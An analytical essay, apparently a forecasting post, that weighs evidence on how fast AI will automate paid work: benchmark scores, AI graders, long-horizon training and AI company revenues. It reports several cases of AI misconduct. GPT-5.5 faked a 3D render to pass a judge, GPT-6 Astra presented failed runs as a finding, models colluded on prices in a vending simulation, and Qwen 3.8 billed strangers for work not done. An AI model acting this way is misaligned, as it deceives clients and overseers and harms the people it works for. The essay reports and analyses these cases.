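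Better conditions explain some of the rise up to July. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Agents had up to 24 hours and a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. These changes make the early scores look too low, since an employer would also use the best available setup. They probably matter less for the November jump, because Anthropic's table lists three other models with scores between 17.9% and 21.3%, compared with 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

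*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats this gain alone as proof that the model can do important things that were previously impossible. That is fair, but a pass-or-fail score can jump without a comparable jump in quality. If a project has ten parts and the client rejects it when any part is bad, a model that does each part properly 80% of the time will complete about 11% of projects. At 90% it will complete about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. Fable 5.2's lead is much smaller on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work marked partly by a list of criteria, where it scores 66.1% and the other models in the same Anthropic table score between 52.0% and 61.8%. The pass-or-fail score is more relevant to automation, because a client who has to repair one part of every project still needs a professional.

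The causes of failure also complicate Hilton's argument. At launch, Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, including drawings that looked like a child's. It found incomplete work, such as truncated videos and missing files, in 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. Some projects had more than one fault. A simple program can detect an empty file or a video that stops after eight seconds, so a good part of the early failure came from faults that are easy to check. Developers could fix those faults with the methods that work for mathematics and software, but the remaining faults may be harder to fix.

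### Longer projects were not harder

METR's task-length measure works well in software, where tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI. In July 2025, METR found that the tasks models could handle were tens of times shorter when the models had to operate a computer through its screen than in software or mathematics. But task lengths were growing at similar rates across these domains.

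That comparison is out of date, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. The comparison was also a poor test of Hilton's argument, because a program can check whether an agent has changed the right setting or filled in the right form. Models were bad at these easily checked tasks, perhaps because developers had not yet trained much on them.

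On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. Current models still cannot transcribe a piece of music well enough, though a skilled person can do it quickly, and they cannot test a game that runs in real time. But they can finish some digital art and programming work in minutes that would take a person hours.

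This weakens a common method of forecasting automation, which is to extend the trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete until it reaches a month or a year of work. An agent that can program for a month may still be unable to transcribe a song. It also means that the automation rate is probably not inflated by counting only small projects. If success does not depend on length, weighting the projects by hours would give a similar figure.

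Checkability is probably the best single guide to how quickly AI learns a kind of work, but developers also have to give the model the right perceptual abilities and tools, and to think the work worth training on. Music transcription, for example, is easy to check, since anyone with a trained ear can compare a score with a recording, and a program could do part of the comparison. AI still has difficulty with it, and the main obstacle seems to be perceiving the music accurately.

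### Why AI graders overrate AI work

Evaluating the projects by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It opened both sets of files in the right programs, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether to accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned the judge's strictness on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. They then tried it on two newer models.

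| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Least possible share of the judge's passes that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If only 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects should have passed, then at most 6.25 of every 17.9 passes, or about 35%, were right. The share of wrong passes could be higher, because the judge may also have rejected some good work.

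This is the closest thing to a direct test of the disagreement between Hilton and the commenter, and it favours Hilton. A judge that worked on older models stopped working when the models improved. For example, in one project GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of its 3D model. The 3D model was crude and untextured, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead. A judge can only catch this by opening the 3D file and examining the shapes, which requires the computer skills that the agents were weakest at.

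The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90 with the human evaluators' ranking. This is encouraging for training because reinforcement learning uses only the differences between scores. If a grader adds the same amount to every score, the average rises by that amount too, so each score's difference from the average, rᵢ − r̄, stays the same. But the judge's errors were not uniform. If it passes a faked picture and fails an honest but plain one, training will produce more faked pictures.

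Companies can also pay people to grade AI's attempts. If three professionals each spent twenty minutes on every attempt, at $50 an hour, grading a million attempts would cost $50 million. A leading AI company can afford that, so cost alone is unlikely to hold back AI's progress on hard-to-check work for many years. But human graders make mistakes too, and a client shown a good-looking bathroom might not have noticed the fake either.

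OpenAI had the same difficulty with GDPval, its 2025 test of AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. It reported that its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. That gap is smaller than the errors on freelance projects, probably because many GDPval tasks produce documents, spreadsheets or slides that a model can read directly.

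In the first GDPval results, published in September 2025, human evaluators rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in almost half of the comparisons. A month later, the best agent passed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests used real professional work and human evaluators, but a reader could have concluded that AI was halfway to automating office work or nowhere near it, depending on which test they looked at. GDPval tasks were shorter and came with most of the context in the prompt, while the freelance projects required finished files in dozens of formats.

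GDPval no longer separates the newest models clearly. Mowshowitz notes that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs with an AI judge. He also prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. Fable 5.2's advantage is largest on difficult, complex and long tasks.

Kan and colleagues think GDPval was wrong to choose its fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few industries and that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's approach is better for estimating what share of the whole economy AI could automate, because government and real estate also employ people.

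### Work inside one organisation

Freelance projects usually come with a written brief, but employees often have to work out what the brief should be. To test how AI handles this, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

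Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it.

The mistakes suggest that the missing 35% includes noticing when a result looks wrong. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their answers so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from and still crammed far too much into one chart. In both cases the model completed the assignment as written, but a competent colleague would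 have noticed the problem. An automatic test would have caught either mistake only if somebody had anticipated it.

Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones, as Hilton would have predicted. In Epoch's research, at least, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. This goes against a comment on Hilton's post that the main bottleneck in mathematics is deciding what to prove.

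Epoch's scores understate progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the researchers keep removing tasks as AI masters them, the average score could stay the same while AI automates more work. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, but it failed at all of them.

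A month later Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index. So the model that could complete 41.3% of freelance projects could not take over the work of a small research organisation. This evidence comes from only 11 tasks at one employer with exacting standards and unusual work.

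Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, comes to a similar view after using Fable 5.2 before its release. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. Its weaknesses are therefore harder to describe, and presumably harder for a busy manager to spot.

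### How quickly the gap is closing

Hard-to-check work seems to have lagged, as Hilton expected, while still improving, as his critic expected. How much this matters for 2033 depends on the size of the lag. Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in user interface design, argues in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* (Nielsen, 2026) that AI masters tasks in order of how easily people can verify the results. He thinks hard-to-check work improves as fast as easy-to-check work but starts later. He expects AI to run whole user studies in 2028, predict usability problems in 2029, and beat people at every design task with a checkable result by 2030. People would still decide what is worth doing and get their colleagues to agree to it.

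If Nielsen is right about the shape of progress, a lag of two or three years on hard-to-check work would not keep automation to a few percent in 2033. AI would by then be as capable at that work as it had been at easy-to-check work in 2030 or 2031, and it is already far along on easy-to-check work. Automation would stay that low only if the lag were much longer or something other than AI's ability held it back.

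The Remote Labor Index gives the best available measure of how fast AI is improving, although it has only three data points. The best agent's odds of completing a project rose from 1 to 39 in October 2025 to about 7 to 10 in November 2026, a 27-fold increase in thirteen months. If the odds only multiply by five every thirteen months from now on, the best model would complete about 78% of the projects by the end of 2027 and 95% by early 2029. Even this may be too fast, because the last few projects on a test are often the hardest and some of the past gain came from better setups. But the projection would have to be off by several years for most of these projects to still be beyond AI in 2033.

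There is also some evidence of wider transfer. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 is substantially better at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no specific training. Epoch AI's results on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, are more mixed. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Gains in general ability have not yet closed this gap. Developers could presumably close it by training models on the game, because its score is automatic and perfect.

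It is less clear how much paid work resembles the projects in the index. Scale Labs drew them from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excluded work that needs physical labour or direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service. Some of the excluded work may be easier to automate than making a 3D model of a ring, and companies already use chatbots for a lot of customer service. Scale Labs also left out projects such as search engine optimisation, where the results can't be judged until long after the freelancer delivers the work.

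## Training AI on work whose results take months to appear

Search engine optimisation is one of many kinds of work whose results arrive long after the worker has finished. A salesperson may spend six months on a customer before the customer decides whether to buy. A manager may need a year to find out whether a new hire was a good choice. Hilton's second reason for expecting slow automation is that AI companies have no cheap way to collect feedback that takes this long to arrive.

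Delayed results slow reinforcement learning because it proceeds in rounds, and each round starts from the model that the last one improved. If training takes 100 rounds, it lasts about four days when each attempt takes an hour, but more than eight years when each takes a month. Running thousands of attempts in parallel makes each round more informative but doesn't shorten it. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether training for month-long work would need an environment that lasts a month, and expected the cost to be "astronomical".

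Slow results also tend to be noisy. Whether a deal closes depends on the customer's budget and rival offers as well as the salesperson. If a new sales approach raised the success rate from 50% to 55%, a company would have to try the old and new approaches on about 1,600 deals each to detect the difference reliably.

It is also hard to tell which decision caused a result. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents run competing companies. A new price takes effect within a week, extra capacity takes three to seven weeks, and research projects typically take 45 to 150 days. A loss on day 200 may come from a project that the agent started on day 60, with dozens of other decisions in between.

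### A lag of two to five years

Where AI improves too slowly at valuable work of this kind, Hilton expects companies to pay for the missing data. The steps would be roughly these:

1. Companies notice that AI is improving too slowly at some valuable kind of work.
2. They decide to pay for data on how such work turns out.
3. They build the means to collect it on a large scale.
4. They train models on it.
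5. Employers put the improved models to work.

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, the third step is the slow one. Hilton thought it might take several years, whereas the equivalent for mathematics was largely in place. He called a lag of two to five years or more "quite plausible" but did not break the figure down.

AI reached research-level mathematics in 2026, so a lag of two to five years would end between 2028 and 2031. Even a five-year lag would leave employers about two years before the end of 2033. The argument also covers only part of the economy. A clerk who processes invoices, for example, hears about most mistakes within days.

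Even measuring how well AI performs long tasks is difficult. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. Lee adds that employers struggle to judge people on projects lasting weeks or months, so there is no agreed standard for judging AI on them.

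### Simulated workplaces and expert graders

Since at least 2025, AI companies have paid for training environments that simulate workplaces. Each consists of a copy of some software, a set of tasks to do in it, and a way of scoring the results. Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* describes start-ups that build copies of Excel or the sales-management program Salesforce. One of them, Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million within two years. A copied website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

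Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected total spending by AI companies to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The news site ForkLog reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on environments and human experts in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Even the larger figures are well below the $50 billion that OpenAI's president told a court the company would spend on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

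Running the practice costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt at $15 per million. Each task then costs $480, or $2,400 if developers reuse it five times. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in showing that cheap ones waste money, but its arithmetic is useful for estimating the cost of longer tasks. Running a simulated vending machine for a year takes a model 60 to 100 million tokens. At the same price, 64 attempts would cost between $58,000 and $96,000. That is expensive, but a leading AI company could afford a thousand such scenarios.

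Most of what these companies buy seems to have little to do with feedback that takes a long time to arrive. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry and found strong growth in office tasks such as finding records in Salesforce, filing reports and editing spreadsheets. A program can check such tasks immediately, but not whether a customer will sign a contract. Reward hacking was one of the interviewees' main concerns.

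Training on experts' predictions of results shortens the wait. For example, an experienced sales manager can judge a pitch in twenty minutes instead of waiting six months for the result. ForkLog reports that about 20% of the contractors at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to AI companies, earn more than $90 an hour. At $100 an hour, OpenAI's whole $1 billion would have bought ten million hours of judgement. Expert grading works well when experts can foresee results, as a lawyer often can when reading a contract. But the model learns the experts' mistakes when they can't foresee results, such as which new product will sell.

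### Shops and companies run by AI

Hilton's example of slow progress was AI managing a small business. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. After the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes to staff far below cost.

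Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a second phase with newer models largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Nobody trained these models to run a shop. Anthropic gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which was one of the most effective changes. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

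Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 appears in the top ten. Epoch AI notes that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

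The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate it would reach $63,000 in 2031, at the far end of Hilton's range. Developers who trained a model directly on the simulation would probably reach that score much sooner, but the model might also learn behavior they don't want. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three models that ran competing machines and could email each other began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Training on profit alone would reward both fixing prices and breaking the agreement.

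Agents get mixed results when they run larger simulated companies. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents a software start-up with $1 million in cash and 500 days to run it. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with, and every model did worse than a simple program following fixed rules. Even Fable 5's best run earned less than that program. The run ended with $47.1 million and cost $386 in model fees, according to *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

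In CEO Arena, where eight AI-run companies compete, GPT-6 Astra made an average profit of about $117,000 on starting cash of $500,000. A fixed set of rules lost $47,000 on average but still beat five of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the fixed rules in CEO Arena but worse than those in CEO-Bench, so whether a model beats fixed rules depends a good deal on how good the rules are.

AI agents have done worse with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each invented and ran five online businesses, with $1,000 to start each one. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours, even before counting the cost of running the models.

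| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Few businesses that people start make a profit in their first three days either, so the losses prove little. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent very little on advertising and turned customers away. Training models on profit after 77 hours would therefore teach them to do nothing. The score would reward building a business only if the trial lasted long enough for the business to become profitable, which is Hilton's point about long-horizon feedback.

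Real trials are also expensive. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and a computer for 72 hours. None earned any revenue, and one, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The experiment cost nearly $3,200, or about $450 per attempt. At that price, the 64 attempts in Mechanize's example would cost about $29,000 and still take three days. If every attempt earned nothing, as these seven did, the model would learn nothing from a score based on revenue.

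### Learning on the job

AI companies could let the businesses that use their agents bear much of this cost. A company would record what its agents did for each business, wait for the results, and train its next model on both. If 100,000 agents each handled ten sales, the company would have a million results after six months, enough to average out most of the luck. It would still get only two rounds of training a year, and businesses would first have to trust the agents with their own customers.

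Many firms already have years of sales records, which would spare AI companies some of the wait. But the records show only the results of decisions people made, so they cannot show how other decisions would have turned out. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects firms with such data to have far more bargaining power than they realise. AI companies may respond by taking over whole lines of business themselves. Andon Labs has done something like this on a small scale. It went from one vending machine to AI-run stores and cafés within a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

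Early results from these shops are uneven. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports strong business in the first two weeks of a café in Stockholm. By September, a visitor to the San Francisco store found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The café's early success may reflect curiosity more than good management.

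Continual learning would let a deployed model keep what it learns, as an employee does. Agents can already do a simple version of this by writing notes. In CEO Arena, each agent starts a new conversation every simulated week and reads a memory file from earlier weeks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made money this way over about 70 simulated weeks. Notes cost little and work with existing models, but they help only if the agent uses them at the right moment. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco store, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the store's policy but forgot it and needed a reminder.

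Changing the model itself after each job would be closer to how people learn. It would also leave the AI company with a different model for every customer, and each one might develop new faults.

### Whether skill requires practice

Reed argues that AI gets good only at what it can practise. For most work, the text that models learn from describes the job but doesn't record anyone doing it. For example, founders can find plenty of written advice about raising money for a start-up, but very little of it shows a whole negotiation from the inside. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not help with work that has no examples. Programming is an exception because the code that models learn from is the work itself.

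Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because nobody knows what customers want until someone offers them something real. A model that practised only on simulated customers would get better at scoring well in the simulation, an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Chen and colleagues found this problem in the Vending-Bench tests, where a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. To avoid it, they used fixed rules for their own simulated customers. GPT-6 Astra led in the simulation and its successor sold nothing to real people, which also fits Reed's argument, although the two tasks were quite different.

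Reed understates how much data exists, since firms keep emails, contracts and sales records that AI companies could buy. People also become good managers with very little feedback from long-term results. Someone who makes one major strategic decision a year has perhaps 30 or 40 results to learn from by retirement. So most of a manager's skill must come from smaller decisions, colleagues, reading and general intelligence, and AI can draw on several of these too.

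On this view, a capable general model with good written instructions may be enough. The best evidence is the second phase of Project Vend, in which Claudius improved with newer models, better tools and a checklist, without any training in shopkeeping. Sevilla and Edelman, researchers at Epoch AI, expect that by 2030 larger models will handle many of the office tasks an entry-level worker can do with little context. They think people will spend more time talking to each other and deciding what to build.

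Written instructions seem to work best against mistakes that someone can name in advance, such as selling below cost. They help less with predicting what strangers will buy. Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. But advertisers find out within hours which version of an advertisement sells, so companies could start training models on this part of running a business without waiting months for results.

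## What AI companies' revenues imply

Hilton's third reason for expecting slow automation was the size of AI companies' revenues. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he started from about 0.01% of world GDP in 2025 and applied OpenAI's projection for itself, tenfold growth in four years, to AI companies as a group twice in a row:

0.01% × 10 × 10 = 1% of world GDP by 2033

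Hilton's starting figure was slightly low. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* gives OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 as $13 billion and world GDP as roughly $110 trillion, so OpenAI's revenue alone was about 0.012% of world GDP. Anthropic took in about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, judging by the growth reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and probably $4 billion to $5 billion for the full year. Together, the two companies' revenue was about 0.016% of world GDP, which would raise Hilton's 1% to 1.6%, a small difference in an estimate this rough.

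The second tenfold increase looked more optimistic than the first. OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, twofold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, or about 7.4-fold in total. Revenue would then need to grow only 36% in 2029 to complete the first tenfold increase. Another tenfold increase by 2033 would require growth of 78% a year for four years, so growth would have to speed up after slowing for three years in a row. Hilton himself called the result very bullish by ordinary standards.

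### Revenue in late 2026

Hilton's extrapolation has so far been far too low. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September and was unchanged at the end of November. After growth and inflation, world GDP is now probably near $120 trillion, so the two companies' combined revenue is roughly 0.11% of it. The extrapolation does not reach 0.1% until 2029, about three years later.

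Most of the unexpected revenue came from Anthropic. Willison (2026) collected the company's announcements, which put its annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, above $30 billion in early April 2026 and above $47 billion in May. OpenAI has also exceeded its 2025 projection, which implied about $30 billion for 2026, but by much less.

Run-rate revenue flatters a growing company, and each company computes it differently. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains Anthropic's method:

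1. Add up what customers paid for usage over the last 28 days and multiply it by 13.
2. Multiply monthly subscription fees by 12.
3. Add the two results.

If customers paid $5 billion for usage in 28 days and $1.33 billion a month in subscriptions, for example, the run rate would be about $81 billion. One busy month can raise the figure a lot. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion during October. Its revenue under standard accounting rules was $17 billion for the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

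OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Landymore (2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*) describes OpenAI's method as adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage from recent data, which is broadly similar to Anthropic's method.

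In September, Axios and other outlets reported a revenue run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI. By OpenAI's usual method, the figure was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces the difference to sales through cloud providers. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

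The withdrawn figure is arguably better for estimating automation, since a customer who replaces a clerk with AI compares the clerk's wage with the whole $100. Using it would raise the combined total to $151 billion, or 0.13% of world GDP. But Hilton's 0.01% was closer to a year's actual revenue than to a run rate. If Anthropic's revenue is about $20 billion in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue for the year will be around $53 billion. OpenAI's may be around $35 billion, judging by how its run rate rose during the year. Together, these would be about 0.07% of world GDP, still three to four times what Hilton's extrapolation gives for 2026.

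### How fast revenue would have to grow

Seven years remain until the end of 2033. Rising from 0.11% to 1% of world GDP in that time would take a ninefold increase, or about 37% growth a year.

| AI revenue as a share of world GDP | In today's dollars | Yearly growth needed to get there by the end of 2033 | Date if revenue doubles every year | Date if revenue triples every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
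| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 37% | early 2030 | late 2028 |
| 3% | $3.6 trillion | 60% | late 2031 | late 2029 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 90% | mid-2033 | early 2031 |

These rates are based on the current size of the world economy. If world GDP grows by 5% a year in dollars, including inflation, revenue would have to grow by about 44%, 68% and 100% a year instead.

All of this is slow compared with the last three years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. It has since passed $130 billion. The run rate tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in both 2025 and 2026. Hilton's 1% now requires growth to fall to a small fraction of its recent rate and stay there.

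Compared with other large companies, though, 37% a year is fast. Epoch AI found only seven US companies in fifty years that grew from $10 billion in revenue to $100 billion in less than a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, taking seven years, or about 39% growth a year, and the median was about 30%. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow almost as fast as Tesla and Meta did, but starting from about $100 billion in revenue.

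Some companies that grew quickly soon stopped growing. Gilead Sciences more than doubled its revenue to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy doubled its revenue to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices rose. Both companies' revenue levelled off and fell over the next two years. Gilead depended on one drug and Cheniere on the price of gas, so they are poor guides to a product that almost any office can use. But much of AI's recent revenue also comes from one kind of customer, people who write software.

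### Whether growth will slow

You and Bye think the revenue growth of 2026 may be a single spurt. Coding agents became good enough for everyday professional use around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and customers rushed to buy them. OpenAI had a similar spurt after it launched ChatGPT. Its revenue was $28 million in 2022, reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. On this view, revenue grows quickly each time AI becomes good enough for a new kind of work and slows as new customers for that work run out. Future growth then depends on how many such thresholds are left, which could include completing large projects without help and doing general office work.

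The opposite view is that revenue would keep growing for as long as the models improve, because every improvement opens new markets before the old ones fill up. Better AI also brings in money that buys more computing power, which produces better AI. This cycle does not need AI to do any research, so it belongs in Hilton's forecast, which excludes the research feedback loop.

You and Bye give no probability for either view, but they point out that if revenue kept tripling, it would equal today's entire world economy in about six years. Either growth will slow before then or AI will have radically changed the economy.

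They also describe how an ordinary slowdown might go, from threefold growth to twofold, then to 50% a year, and finally to the 20–30% of mature technology companies. It is easy to work out where this would lead:

- If revenue triples in 2027, doubles in 2028, grows by 50% in 2029 and then by 25% a year, it reaches about $2.9 trillion by the end of 2033, or 2.4% of today's world GDP.
- If it only doubles in 2027, grows by 50% in 2028 and then by 25% a year, it reaches $1.2 trillion, or 1.0%.

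Both shares would be almost 30% lower if the world economy grew by 5% a year in dollars. So Hilton's 1% still looks reasonable if AI companies' revenue growth starts slowing now, about as it has at other technology companies. His original calculation was wrong, because he assumed that revenue would grow at a steady 78% a year from a much lower base.

The latest figures show some slowing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. But Ehsan reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its November stock market listing that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

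Companies selling shares have legal reasons to include such warnings, and earlier ones were premature. Near the start of 2026, Epoch AI noted reports that both companies expected to grow more slowly that year than their past trends implied. Anthropic's growth already seemed to have slowed from tenfold a year to sevenfold, but its revenue run rate then rose ninefold in ten months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weaker third quarter on Anthropic's products. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, some had concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was a strong competitor. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. October fits that forecast, as the run rate jumped 14% after rising only about 9% over the previous two months combined.

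OpenAI's plateau is harder to dismiss. Its revenue run rate grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed at $50 billion for two months, about 20% below the company's target. Forlini cites the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and growing competition, including from Google's newest model. Landymore reports that customers had not increased their spending. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the highest-scoring models on tests of professional work, so better scores do not reliably increase revenue.

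Two months of data from one company is too little to show that demand is running out, especially since Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in one of those months. Some of OpenAI's lost growth probably went to competitors. In February, OpenAI was still forecasting revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Reaching that from $50 billion would require growth of a little over 50% a year, which is between the rates needed to reach 1% and 3% of world GDP.

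### From revenue to work replaced

A firm has little reason to replace a worker with AI unless the AI costs less. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a year for AI that does work for which it used to pay $100,000 in wages. The price is then a fraction p = 0.2 of the wages saved, and every dollar of AI revenue corresponds to five dollars of labour replaced. In general:

labour replaced = AI revenue / p

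If AI companies' revenue is 1% of GDP and p = 0.2, AI has replaced labour worth 5% of GDP. The share automated is a share of wages, which make up roughly 60% of GDP in the US, so labour worth 5% of GDP is about 8% of all paid work.

| AI revenue as a share of GDP | Share automated at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 17% |
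| 3% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 33% | 83% | impossible |

The last entry would be 167% of all wages, so revenue could not reach 10% of GDP at that price by replacing existing work alone. The other shares are too high because they are calculated as if every dollar of revenue paid for AI that takes over work people used to be paid for.

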